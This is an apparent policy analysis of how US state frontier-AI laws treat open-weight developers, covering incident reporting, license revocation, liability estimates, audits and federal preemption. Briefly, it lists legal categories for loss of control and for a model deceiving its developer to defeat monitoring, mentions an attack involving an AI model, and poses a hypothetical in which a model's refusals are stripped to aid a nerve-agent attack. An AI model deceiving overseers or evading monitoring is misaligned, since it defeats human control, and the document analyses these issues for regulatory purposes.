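|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to weights, or their unauthorized modification or removal, causing death or bodily injury | Covers theft and tampering | Depends on the license |
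| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Covered | Covered if the release materially contributed |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | Covered | Unclear, because the developer had no control to lose |
| A model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Covered, except in tests designed to elicit it | Hardly possible, because the developer is not monitoring |

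The word "unauthorized" causes the most trouble. Under a permissive license, the developer authorizes everyone to download and change the weights, so the startup's fine-tuning could not be an unauthorized modification. But if the license forbade users to remove the model's safeguards, someone who removed them would arguably be modifying the weights without authorization, and the developer would have to report it if one person was hurt as a result. A developer with a stricter license would therefore have more incidents to report than one that allowed everything.

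Drafters could avoid this by limiting the first kind of event to "unreleased" weights, the word SB 53 already uses in the duty to describe cybersecurity practices. A state would then lose some reports about deaths involving modified models. To keep them, it could require developers to report any death they learn was caused by a modified version of their model, whatever the license allowed. Developers would then file more reports about open-weight models, but the duty would at least depend on the harm and the developer's knowledge of it.

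Reporting deadlines matter more when the developer starts with little information. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and California gives them 15 days. A company that hosts its model can spend those three days reading its logs, but an open developer may have only a news report that mentions its model and no way to tell whether the attacker used the original or one of many modified versions.

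In her signing memo for the RAISE Act, Governor Hochul addressed this problem by letting developers state in a report the limits of what they know about models that unaffiliated parties have changed. This is sensible, because a developer required to give a complete account in three days would either guess or delay. But a memo does not have the force of a statute, so a state that copies the idea should put it in the act or a regulation, where developers can rely on it in court. The state should also require developers to amend a report if they learn more, which California allows but does not require.

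In published summaries, CSIS gives the Illinois reporting deadline as 15 days, while law firms give it as 72 hours. A developer that reports within 72 hours would meet either deadline. The duty does not begin until January 2028.

### License revocation in the AI Transparency Act

California has already tried to make developers withdraw models from other people. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), or SB 942, required providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users to embed a hidden label in what their systems produced. If a provider licensed its system, the contract had to require the licensee to keep the labeling capability. A provider that knew a licensee had disabled that capability had to revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

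The clause met the knowledge part of Slater's principle because it applied only to violations the provider knew about. It did not meet the control part because it was written as if every provider could cancel a license. A company selling access to its servers can do that by closing an account, but many open licenses don't give the developer the right to cancel.

Legislators amended the act in 2025, and Senator Josh Becker proposed further changes in 2026 with SB 1000. The March version of the bill shortened the deadline to 48 hours, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1000* (2026), and removed the million-user threshold. Without the threshold, the act would cover open developers' small projects, such as an image model published for anyone to download. Open developers were slow to react, and in April the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection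 Committee's *SB 1000* (2026) listed no timely opposition.

#### The objection and the rebuttal

The code-sharing site GitHub later joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for amendments. They objected that a duty to revoke would conflict with open source licenses, which are perpetual and irrevocable so that people can build on software without fearing that its author will withdraw permission. They said the duty would also create uncertainty for every project that reused the code. The coalition considered revocation unnecessary because the act already covered developers who modify and deploy AI systems. It proposed following the EU's transparency code of practice, under which open source developers need only describe good practice to downstream users in their documentation.

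The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, disputed this in a template letter for Californians to send to their senators. It accused the companies of "purposely misunderstanding open source licensing" to oppose a law they dislike, and argued that none of them releases a complete generative AI system under an open source license. It added that even the strictest open source licenses, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), already provide for legal requirements of this kind, citing section 7 of version 2 and section 12 of version 3.

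Under those sections, a person who cannot satisfy both the license and their other legal obligations may not distribute the software at all. This shows that the GPL can coexist with a law that restricts distribution, but it doesn't address the question the coalition raised, because neither section lets the original author revoke the license of someone who has followed its terms but broken a California labeling law. The Conservancy's other point is stronger as a criticism of the companies than as a defense of the clause, because even if none of them had a fully open system, a university or an independent programmer might publish one.

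The coalition's claim that modifiers already had duties was convincing for SB 1000, particularly after the bill dropped the user threshold. The claim would be much weaker for SB 53, because the startup in the nerve agent case appears to have no duties under that bill.

A blog post from August, *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, takes a position between the two sides. Amendments on June 9 had limited the revocation duty to an "identifiable" licensee and stated that providers did not have to monitor or investigate anyone. The post concludes that the duty would barely affect someone who publishes weights under a permissive license, because they would have no licensees "in the relevant sense". That may be too confident, because a company that posts a modified model under its own name is easy to identify and is using the original under a license. The post still calls one clause unworkable,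 which required a licensee to stop making any copy or modified version available after a termination. The clause assumes that one provider's decision can bind a whole chain of recipients, but open licenses usually give each recipient permission that does not depend on the others.

#### The final text

Governor Newsom signed SB 1000 on September 30, 2026, and it took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new procedure, which gives the provider an alternative to revocation.

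| Version | What the provider must do once it knows | What the licensee must do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 942 (2024) | Revoke the license within 96 hours | Stop using the system after revocation |
| SB 1000, August 2026 draft | Terminate an identifiable licensee's authorization within 72 hours | Stop using the system or making it available |
| SB 1000 as enacted | Within 72 hours, terminate the authorization or notify an identifiable licensee | Within 96 hours of a notice, fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and report back |

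If a notified licensee fails to report back, or reports that it did neither, the provider must report the noncompliance to the Attorney General. The provider must also tell licensees about their obligations when it first licenses the system, which an open developer can do in the documentation. As in the August draft, the provider has no duty to monitor licensees.

An open developer can meet all of these requirements. Suppose it learns on a Monday morning that a named company has removed the labels. It can send the company a notice by Thursday morning. The company, which controls the modified system, then has until the following Monday to fix it or take it down. If it does neither, the developer reports it to the state. The developer never has to cancel the company's license or change anyone else's copy.

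Like revocation, the procedure will not stop a person who ignores notices. The more serious problem for a frontier safety law is delay, because a week may be acceptable when an image generator lacks labels but not when someone is using a model to carry out an attack. A drafter adapting the procedure could require the developer to notify the authorities at the same time as the licensee, and to send the notice to any hosting company or download site it knows is distributing the dangerous version.

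Such a duty suits download sites because they can remove files. AB 853, a 2025 amendment to the AI Transparency Act, already imposes a similar one. According to the text quoted in the August post, starting January 1, 2027, a hosting platform may not "knowingly" make available a system that lacks the required disclosures. The author fears that sites will filter uploads or block users in California instead of examining each model. A legislature could reduce that risk by defining knowledge as having received a specific notice about a specific model, and by giving the uploader a chance to reply before removal, except in an emergency.

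SB 1000 still leaves open developers with problems. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), it removed the user threshold, so many more of them now have labeling duties. Morrison Foerster adds that the hidden labels must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Someone who has the weights can often disable the labeling step, so an open developer must hope that a court will read "to the extent technically feasible" generously. A frontier law that required refusals to survive fine-tuning would create the same difficulty.

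### The open-source exclusion in the age-signal law

California corrected a second law, the Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 (AB 1043), by changing who it covered. The act requires operating systems to collect users' ages and signal one of four age ranges to applications. This was a problem for volunteer-run systems such as Linux, partly because they lack user accounts. Slater explains that the law also seemed to make people who had contributed code to an operating system or application responsible for the age signal, even though a programmer who had written a small component would not have known who was using it.

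Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who wrote the law, introduced an exemption in February 2026 after criticism from Linux developers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Her AB 1856 excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify the software". Tom's Hardware's *California lawmakers unanimously pass Linux exemption from age-verification law* reports that the common open source licenses meet this test, so Linux systems such as Debian and Ubuntu fall outside the law. Another exclusion covers components that developers do not offer to consumers as stand-alone applications through a covered store. Windows, macOS, iOS and Android must still collect ages from January 1, 2027.

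The exclusion stayed in the bill through a round of Senate amendments. The Senate approved the bill unanimously on August 26, and the Assembly approved it 69–0 the next day, according to Linuxiac's *California’s Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact*. Newsom has since signed it, according to Mondaq's *California’s 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026). Colorado's age law has a similar exclusion.

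A license test is simple because anyone can read a license and see whether the exclusion applies, but it is a less reliable way to tell how much control the publisher keeps. A wealthy company could publish an operating system under an open license and still run a central account service that would make it easy to collect users' ages. According to Tom's Hardware, it is unclear whether the law covers SteamOS, which the games company Valve builds from open source parts but distributes with its own proprietary software.

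Copying this exclusion into a frontier safety law would go too far. Age collection was a poor fit for Linux projects because many of them never had the accounts it required. A company that trains a frontier model can test it, secure the weights and publish a report before release, whatever license it later chooses. The exclusion would free the company from duties it can meet, and would give a developer with alarming test results a reason to publish the weights to escape the law. Slater does not ask for such an exemption and points to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as another approach. That law largely excludes free and open source software supplied outside commercial activity, but places lighter duties on some organizations that support it.

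For frontier models, a limit on particular duties would work better than an exclusion for particular licenses. A state could keep the duties that apply before release and provide that nothing in the act requires a developer to monitor, change or recall copies outside its control. The limit should also cover companies that mainly sell hosted access, since they cannot control published copies of their models either. Slater warns that corrections like California's require people with technical and legal expertise to take part in the legislative process, and many open source projects cannot afford that. Including the limit in the first version of a bill would spare those projects some of that work.

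## Setting penalties, liability and independent checks

Before a company publishes a model's weights, its lawyers will estimate what it could lose by breaking the law and how likely that loss is. Two laws with identical duties can therefore lead to different release decisions if one carries a modest fine and the other exposes the company to damages.

### How liability enters a release decision

As a simplification, suppose that a company publishes its weights if

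B > C + p × L

where B is the benefit it expects from publishing instead of keeping the model hosted, C is the cost of complying with the law, p is the probability that a court holds it liable, and L is the amount it would then have to pay.

California's SB 1047 would have tied part of a developer's liability to the cost of training. The Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If that compute cost $100 million, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation injured someone, harmed or took property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also have sought monetary damages, including punitive damages, without a cap.

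California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, regardless of how much the model cost to train. The amount depends on how severe the violation is. The enforcement section does not mention damages.

The table assumes a benefit of $15 million, a compliance cost of $3 million, a 5% probability of liability and, in the last row, damages of $500 million. None of these figures comes from a real company. SB 1047 would probably have cost more to comply with than SB 53 does.

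| Case | Liability (L) | Expected liability (p × L) | Total expected cost | Does the company publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.05 million | $3.05 million | Yes |
| SB 1047, penalty only | $10 million | $0.5 million | $3.5 million | Yes |
| SB 1047, penalty and damages | $510 million | $25.5 million | $28.5 million | No |

On these assumptions, neither penalty would stop the release by itself, even if the company were certain to pay it. With damages included, the company would keep its weights private if it thought the probability of liability was above about 2.4%:

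(15 − 3) ÷ 510 ≈ 0.024

The standard of conduct matters as well as the cap. Suppose one statute names the tests a developer must run, and running them for $3 million lowers the probability of liability to 0.1%. The expected cost is about $3.5 million, so the developer releases the model openly. Another statute requires "reasonable care", and the same $3 million of testing leaves a 3% chance that a jury will find the developer careless. The expected cost is now $18.3 million, so the developer offers the model only as a hosted service. It could spend more on precautions, but it would not know which ones would satisfy a jury.

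Uncertainty also discourages release even when the average estimate is favorable. If one lawyer puts the probability at 0.5% and another at 5%, the company cannot tell whether it is above or below the break-even point of 2.4%. Many directors would refuse to risk $510 million for a gain of $12 million even if the odds were good.

Liability restrains wealthy open developers more than poor ones with equally dangerous models, because a developer can't lose much more than its assets. If a startup has $20 million in assets and a 5% chance of being held liable, its expected liability is about $1 million, however bad the disaster. SB 1047 would have let courts hold affiliates jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying, but that would not have helped against a startup that simply had little money.

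The formula also leaves out the public. Most of the benefit of open weights goes to people who download them for free, so a company facing full liability might withhold a model that was worth publishing. Without liability, the company can ignore harm to strangers and might publish one that does more harm than good. Opponents of state burdens on open release worry more about losing useful models, while people who want to prevent some releases worry more about harmful ones being published.

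### Enforcement in California, New York and Illinois

Only the state attorney general can enforce each of the three laws, and none gives private citizens a right to sue over a violation, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the Illinois penalties, which rise for repeat violations. New York's penalties follow the same scale, as Governor Hochul announced when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

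| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Private lawsuits under the act | Only by employees over whistleblower rights | None | None |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

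For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. A fine that size is unlikely to stop a company from publishing a model. But California can impose it for a missing report, a false statement or a broken commitment before anyone is hurt, while SB 1047's percentage penalties required harm or an imminent threat.

Letting only the attorney general enforce the act protects open developers from large numbers of claims under it by people harmed by modified copies of their models. It also makes the law more predictable, because one office can explain how it interprets the statute. But if the attorney general lacks the staff or the will to act, nobody else can enforce the developer's duties to the public.

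SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a company publishes weights that its own framework required it to withhold, a court would probably treat the release as one violation. An opposing lawyer might argue that each download is a separate violation, which would make the penalty grow with the model's popularity. Drafters could prevent that argument by stating that a release counts as one violation, however many people copy the weights.

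### What negligence law still allows

SB 53 preserves rights and remedies under other laws, so its $1 million cap does not limit what victims can recover in a negligence suit. Victims must generally prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. Courts have little experience applying these rules to open-weight models. In the earlier example, a startup weakened a model's refusals, and a stranger used the modified model to make a nerve agent that injured 60 people. The victims could sue both the startup and the company that trained the original model.

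The company would first argue that it owed the victims no duty. People usually have no duty to control strangers, but a person whose own conduct creates a foreseeable risk may owe a duty to those it endangers. The victims would point out that developers know how easily people remove a model's refusals. The company would answer that it published a general tool with many lawful uses.

To decide whether the company took reasonable care, a court might weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this in 1947 as a formula, under which a defendant is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the company skipped a $200,000 test that would have reduced the chance of a $500 million disaster by a tenth of a percentage point:

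0.001 × $500 million = $500,000

Skipping the test looks careless, because the test would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Keeping the weights private is a much more expensive precaution. On the earlier assumptions, it would cost the company $12 million, plus whatever users would lose. If it reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, it would prevent $5 million in expected harm, and publishing would look reasonable. With a five-point reduction, the figure would be $25 million, and publishing would look reasonable only if users stood to lose more than $13 million. Juries seldom have numbers like these, but the formula shows why evidence of the benefits of open release can matter in a negligence case.

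The victims would also have to show that the release caused the attack. If the stranger could have used another public model just as easily, the company could argue that its release made no difference. It could also argue that a deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. That defense is weaker when the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The startup would have the most trouble using this defense because it weakened the model's refusals itself, but it may have little money to pay damages.

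The documents that SB 53 requires could help the company if they show a careful assessment, or the victims if there is evidence that the company ignored its own framework. California courts can presume negligence when a defendant has violated a statute designed to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, though the company would argue that SB 53 is a disclosure law. A disclaimer in the model's license would not help the company much, since the victims never agreed to it.

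The victims might also bring a product liability claim, which can succeed without proof of carelessness if a product was defective. The law is unsettled on whether downloadable weights count as a product. These claims exist whether or not a state passes a frontier law, so the company should include them in its calculation under SB 53 too. A drafter estimating a new law's effect should count only the liability it adds.

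### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois's audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, which gives developers time to build their compliance programs (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each year, a large frontier developer must hire a third party to check its compliance with the act's section on frontier AI frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). A developer that qualifies later has 90 days before the duty starts. Auditors must have demonstrated competence, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's results (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

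California's privacy committee examined the Illinois bill a few days before Governor JB Pritzker signed it. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains, auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, and developers must give them all the materials they reasonably need. The audit report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
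- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out its policies;
- the people who took part and how the auditor managed conflicts of interest;
- the methods used and the information reviewed.

The lead auditor must sign the report. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see it, but the public gets only a high-level summary on the developer's website. SB 1047 would have required developers to publish the report itself, with redactions for safety and trade secrets. The Illinois act's language on internal controls closely follows SB 1047's, and DLA Piper notes that the act does not define the term.

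In principle, this kind of audit treats open and hosted developers alike, because it doesn't require a company to control other people's copies of its model. The auditor checks whether the company has a framework on the required subjects and follows it. The company can prove this with test records, minutes of the release decision and evidence of how it secured the weights before release.

Audits affect hosted and open developers differently in two ways. An auditor who finds in November that a company skipped a test in March can persuade a hosted developer to add a filter or withdraw the model. If the company published the weights in April, the finding can improve only its next release. The auditor may also base its idea of best practice on hosted companies and recommend monitoring that an open developer cannot carry out. A state could address both problems by requiring an audit of the release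 decision before a company publishes frontier weights, and by telling auditors not to count a developer's lack of control over published copies as a deficiency.

Passing an audit of procedures is also little evidence that a model is safe, because a company that follows a weak framework exactly will pass. The California committee reports that Anthropic proposed a more demanding review in June 2026. Independent evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models, judge its risk report and publish any disagreement with its main conclusions. For an open-weight model, the evaluator would need that access before release. In an accompanying essay, Dario Amodei wrote that authorities should be able to have unsafe releases "blocked or reversed", but only blocking would work for open weights.

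Auditors may have little to examine in the first Illinois audits, since the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day. MultiState sees an advantage in the delay because it gives the field about a year and a half to develop the necessary expertise.

#### Why California and New York dropped audits

California twice came close to requiring audits. SB 1047 would have required them from January 2026. An early version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols, and the Attorney General would have received the results. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. MultiState reports that New York also dropped audits from its law, although advocates had pushed for them.

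The California committee's best explanation comes from a letter opposing AB 1405 from the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. They called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said the field had no common standards or rules of professional conduct. These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but their objection is reasonable, and it is especially strong for open-weight models, because an auditor would need to understand how people modify them. In September 2026, California passed two laws to build up the auditing profession without requiring anyone to use an auditor.

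### California's verification organizations and auditor registry

SB 813 creates a state designation for expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how auditors can apply and what they must show. Designated organizations must have expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing methods to measure them. A developer may pay them at market rates, but payment cannot depend on the result.

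Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods, and the agency considers whether the applicant has enough technical staff and manages conflicts of interest. A designated organization must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organization, for example over a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

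AB 1405 covers a wider group. It requires the same agency to set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must be registered. Registration does not certify quality, and the state must publish a statement that it is not an endorsement.

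| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Auditors that want a special designation | Anyone who audits AI controls needed for compliance with state law |
| Deadline | Criteria by January 1, 2028 | Registry by January 1, 2029 |
| Independence | No dependence on the developer, and no pay tied to results | No auditing one's own work, and no job talks with the developer during an audit |
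| Where reports go | Annual report on methods to the agency and Legislature | Audit report to the company that the auditor examined |
| Does it require developers to have audits? | No | No |

AB 1405 also bars an auditor from assigning anyone to an audit who, as the developer's employee in the previous 12 months, had major responsibility for the subject of the audit. Auditors must describe any gaps in their evidence or access and keep their records for 10 years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can meet some of the requirements by following their profession's existing rules.

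#### Whether an open developer can qualify

Under both laws, California designates or registers the auditor, not the developer or its model, so an open developer has no status to qualify for. It can hire a verification organization on the same terms as a hosted developer, and SB 813 contains no clause about open weights. The fairness of the results will depend on the methods each organization chooses.

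The agency's criteria could still put open developers at a disadvantage. SB 813 directs it to consider how well an organization can assess a model "in operation". If the agency took this to mean observing a live service, the organizations it designated might be poorly prepared to assess weights before release. A better reading is that the auditor can itself run the model, fine-tune it and test the modified versions. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The act does not reserve a place for open developers, but the agency could invite them.

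Open weights can also make an auditor more independent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models when it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI provided the access free, and METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. An investigator with an open-weight model would still have to pay for computing, but could run the model without the developer's money or permission.

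#### The safe harbor that disappeared

SB 813 began as a more ambitious bill with a safe harbor, a rule that protects a developer from some liability if it meets stated conditions. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes the 2025 version, under which the Attorney General would have designated private organizations to certify models and applications. Each organization would have needed a plan for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and models that act on their own. If someone sued a developer over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

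Later versions dropped the presumption. In July 2026, the privacy committee proposed a much weaker rule, and the signed act contains a version of it. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone performed an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the action. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the program voluntary, and the act does not create liability solely for failing to follow its standards.

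No safe harbor survived, though an audit may help a developer persuade a jury that it was careful. A developer that releases its model openly should have the audit cover versions with the refusals removed. Otherwise, someone harmed by a modified copy could argue that the auditor examined a different model.

### Whether to offer a safe harbor

The release calculation supports a safe harbor because it gives an open developer a strong reason to seek a legal answer before it publishes. If certification costs $2 million and reduces the probability of liability from 3% to 1%, the expected cost under the earlier figures falls from $18.3 million to $10.1 million, and the company can publish. If certification also requires thorough tests of modified versions, the public benefits from a precaution that the company might otherwise have skipped.

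A safe harbor risks giving developers more protection than their precautions justify. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

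An open developer could easily meet those conditions before release. But the bill would also protect a developer that carelessly overlooked a serious danger, because negligence is neither intentional nor reckless. In the nerve agent case, the 60 victims might have nobody to sue except the startup and the stranger. The bill would provide certainty by making injured people bear the losses from the developer's mistakes, though supporters could argue that open release needs that much certainty.

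A safe harbor can also favor companies that can afford certification. A $2 million certificate is a small expense for Meta but could be more than a nonprofit expects to gain from an entire release. If courts or customers came to treat certification as standard, the nonprofit would look careless for releasing an uncertified model. The state could reduce this problem by paying for small developers' assessments, or by protecting any developer that ran the required tests and published the results, even without a certificate.

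For open release, the protection should depend on what the developer did and knew when it published the weights. If a certificate lapsed whenever someone found a new way to modify the model, it would not give the developer the certainty it was meant to provide. A reasonable compromise is a rebuttable presumption in favor of a developer that tested modified versions, had an independent expert check the results and followed its own limits. The developer would lose the presumption if it hid a bad result or failed to warn the public about a serious danger it learned of later.

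A state should also settle who is responsible for modified versions before it decides whom to protect. Senate Amendment 2 to Illinois SB 315 offers suitable wording. Under it, the person who originally trained a model is not the "frontier developer" of a version created by an unaffiliated person, and whoever modifies the model is a frontier developer only if they meet the definition themselves. The original developer would therefore not face statutory penalties for the modified version, but could still face a negligence claim over its own decision to publish.

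## Staying within the limits on state power

A state may lack the power to enforce its law even after settling coverage, duties and penalties. Congress can override state rules, the Constitution restricts state burdens on interstate trade, and the First Amendment protects speech, which may include publishing a model's weights. These limits affect a clause that blocks an open release differently from one that only requires a report.

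### Federal action without a statute

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject. The broadest attempt to do this for AI failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The Trump administration then acted on its own, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws part of the money in BEAD, a federal broadband program. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally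 burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

None of these steps repeals a state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state law. He is right about the executive order. Under it, the federal government can challenge state laws in court and withhold some grants, but it must still persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal statute invalidates the state law. An agency's regulations can displace state law if Congress gave the agency that power, but a policy statement, which is not a regulation, cannot.

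xAI and the Justice Department did sue over Colorado's AI Act, which concerned discrimination by AI systems, not catastrophic risk. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court had ruled. No court appears to have decided whether a state frontier law is valid, so drafters have to reason from cases about other subjects.

Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. In February the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to Utah's HB 286, a Republican-sponsored frontier AI bill with the same thresholds as SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

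### The bills in Congress

Two members of the House, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not rules on deployment and distribution, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Publishing weights is a form of distribution, so a state might have kept its rules on open release while losing its rules on training. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could still preempt the state frontier laws. On June 16, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over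 federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. Section 9 of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The ban has no time limit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the ban targets. A court might still have to decide whether duties already in force count as "new".

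| State provision | Would the July text displace it? |
|---|---|
| Frameworks and transparency reports | Yes |
| Annual audits, as in Illinois | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Yes |
| State approval as a condition of release | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection, as in Connecticut | Probably not |
| Ban on releasing weights that fail the developer's own tests | Possibly not |
| Rules for businesses that run a model | No, if they place no duties on the developer |
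| Ordinary negligence claims | Probably not |

None of the three areas covers a simple prohibition on release like the one New York dropped. The bill could therefore displace California's reports but leave a release ban in place, which would be odd because a ban burdens open release much more. A developer would argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme, in which the developer decides whether to deploy a model unless the government issues an emergency order. Congress could settle the point by adding release decisions to the three areas or by expressly leaving them to the states.

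The bill would also impose federal duties on open developers. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a company that hosted a model and published its weights later would have to produce a second transparency report if the release required a new risk assessment. State drafters could copy that wording to close the same gap in SB 53. The bill's incident rule would be less suitable to copy. It counts any unauthorized modification of weights as an incident, even if nobody is hurt, so a developer whose license forbade removing a model's refusals might have to report, within 72 hours, every removal it learned of.

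In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's deployment, and the order would normally extend to fine-tuned and merged versions. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It would probably not bind someone running a copy independently, so it could stop the developer from distributing the model further but could not recall copies already downloaded.

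#### Status in December 2026

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee the day it was introduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, and the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless the old one passes it first. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws survive. Ten days later, she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

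Jung (2026) wrote before the election, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that preemption would take a bipartisan deal. It still would, because Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, short of the 60 senators normally needed to end debate and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto.

A federal floor would override weaker state rules but leave stricter ones in place. This would be awkward for open release, because states could keep restrictions on open developers but lose provisions that exempt them from a duty.

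### The dormant Commerce Clause

Under the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has not legislated. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) uses this doctrine to make a16z's case against broad state AI laws. It relies mainly on two principles. The first, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), is that a law's burden on interstate trade may not be "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The second is that a state may not control conduct that takes place entirely outside its borders.

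They argue that state laws make startups across the country pay for testing, audits and paperwork that do little for local residents. Open developers are hit hardest because they cannot keep a model out of one state. A developer in Seattle could forbid use of its model in New York and still face liability there, since anyone could easily get around the ban.

The leading modern case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, although nearly all the pork its residents ate came from other states. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' challenge 5–4. Producers could change all their farms, keep separate herds for California or stop selling there, and they could pass on at least some of the cost to customers.

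*Ross* gives defenders of state AI laws a strong reply, because all nine justices refused to adopt a near-automatic rule against state laws with effects in other states. Perault and Ramaswamy say "some commentators" believe that out-of-state reach is no longer a separate ground for striking down a law, which understates the decision's support for that view. To dispute that view, they can still cite a 2025 appeals court decision against a Minnesota law on drug prices.

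They also understate a point in their favor by writing that a majority found the burden in *Ross* insufficient. Only four of the five justices in the majority did. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden but that judges could not weigh it against Californians' moral objections. The four dissenters would have let the challenge proceed. A future challenger may therefore find five justices willing to take high costs seriously. The challenger would then have to persuade them that judges can weigh those costs against a small chance of mass death, which is no easier than weighing them against cruelty to pigs.

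SB 53 looks fairly safe under this test. It applies equally to California and out-of-state companies, its heaviest duties fall on firms with over $500 million in revenue, and writing a report costs about the same wherever its readers live. The a16z argument about startups without a general counsel is weak here because few such startups train models above 10^26 operations.

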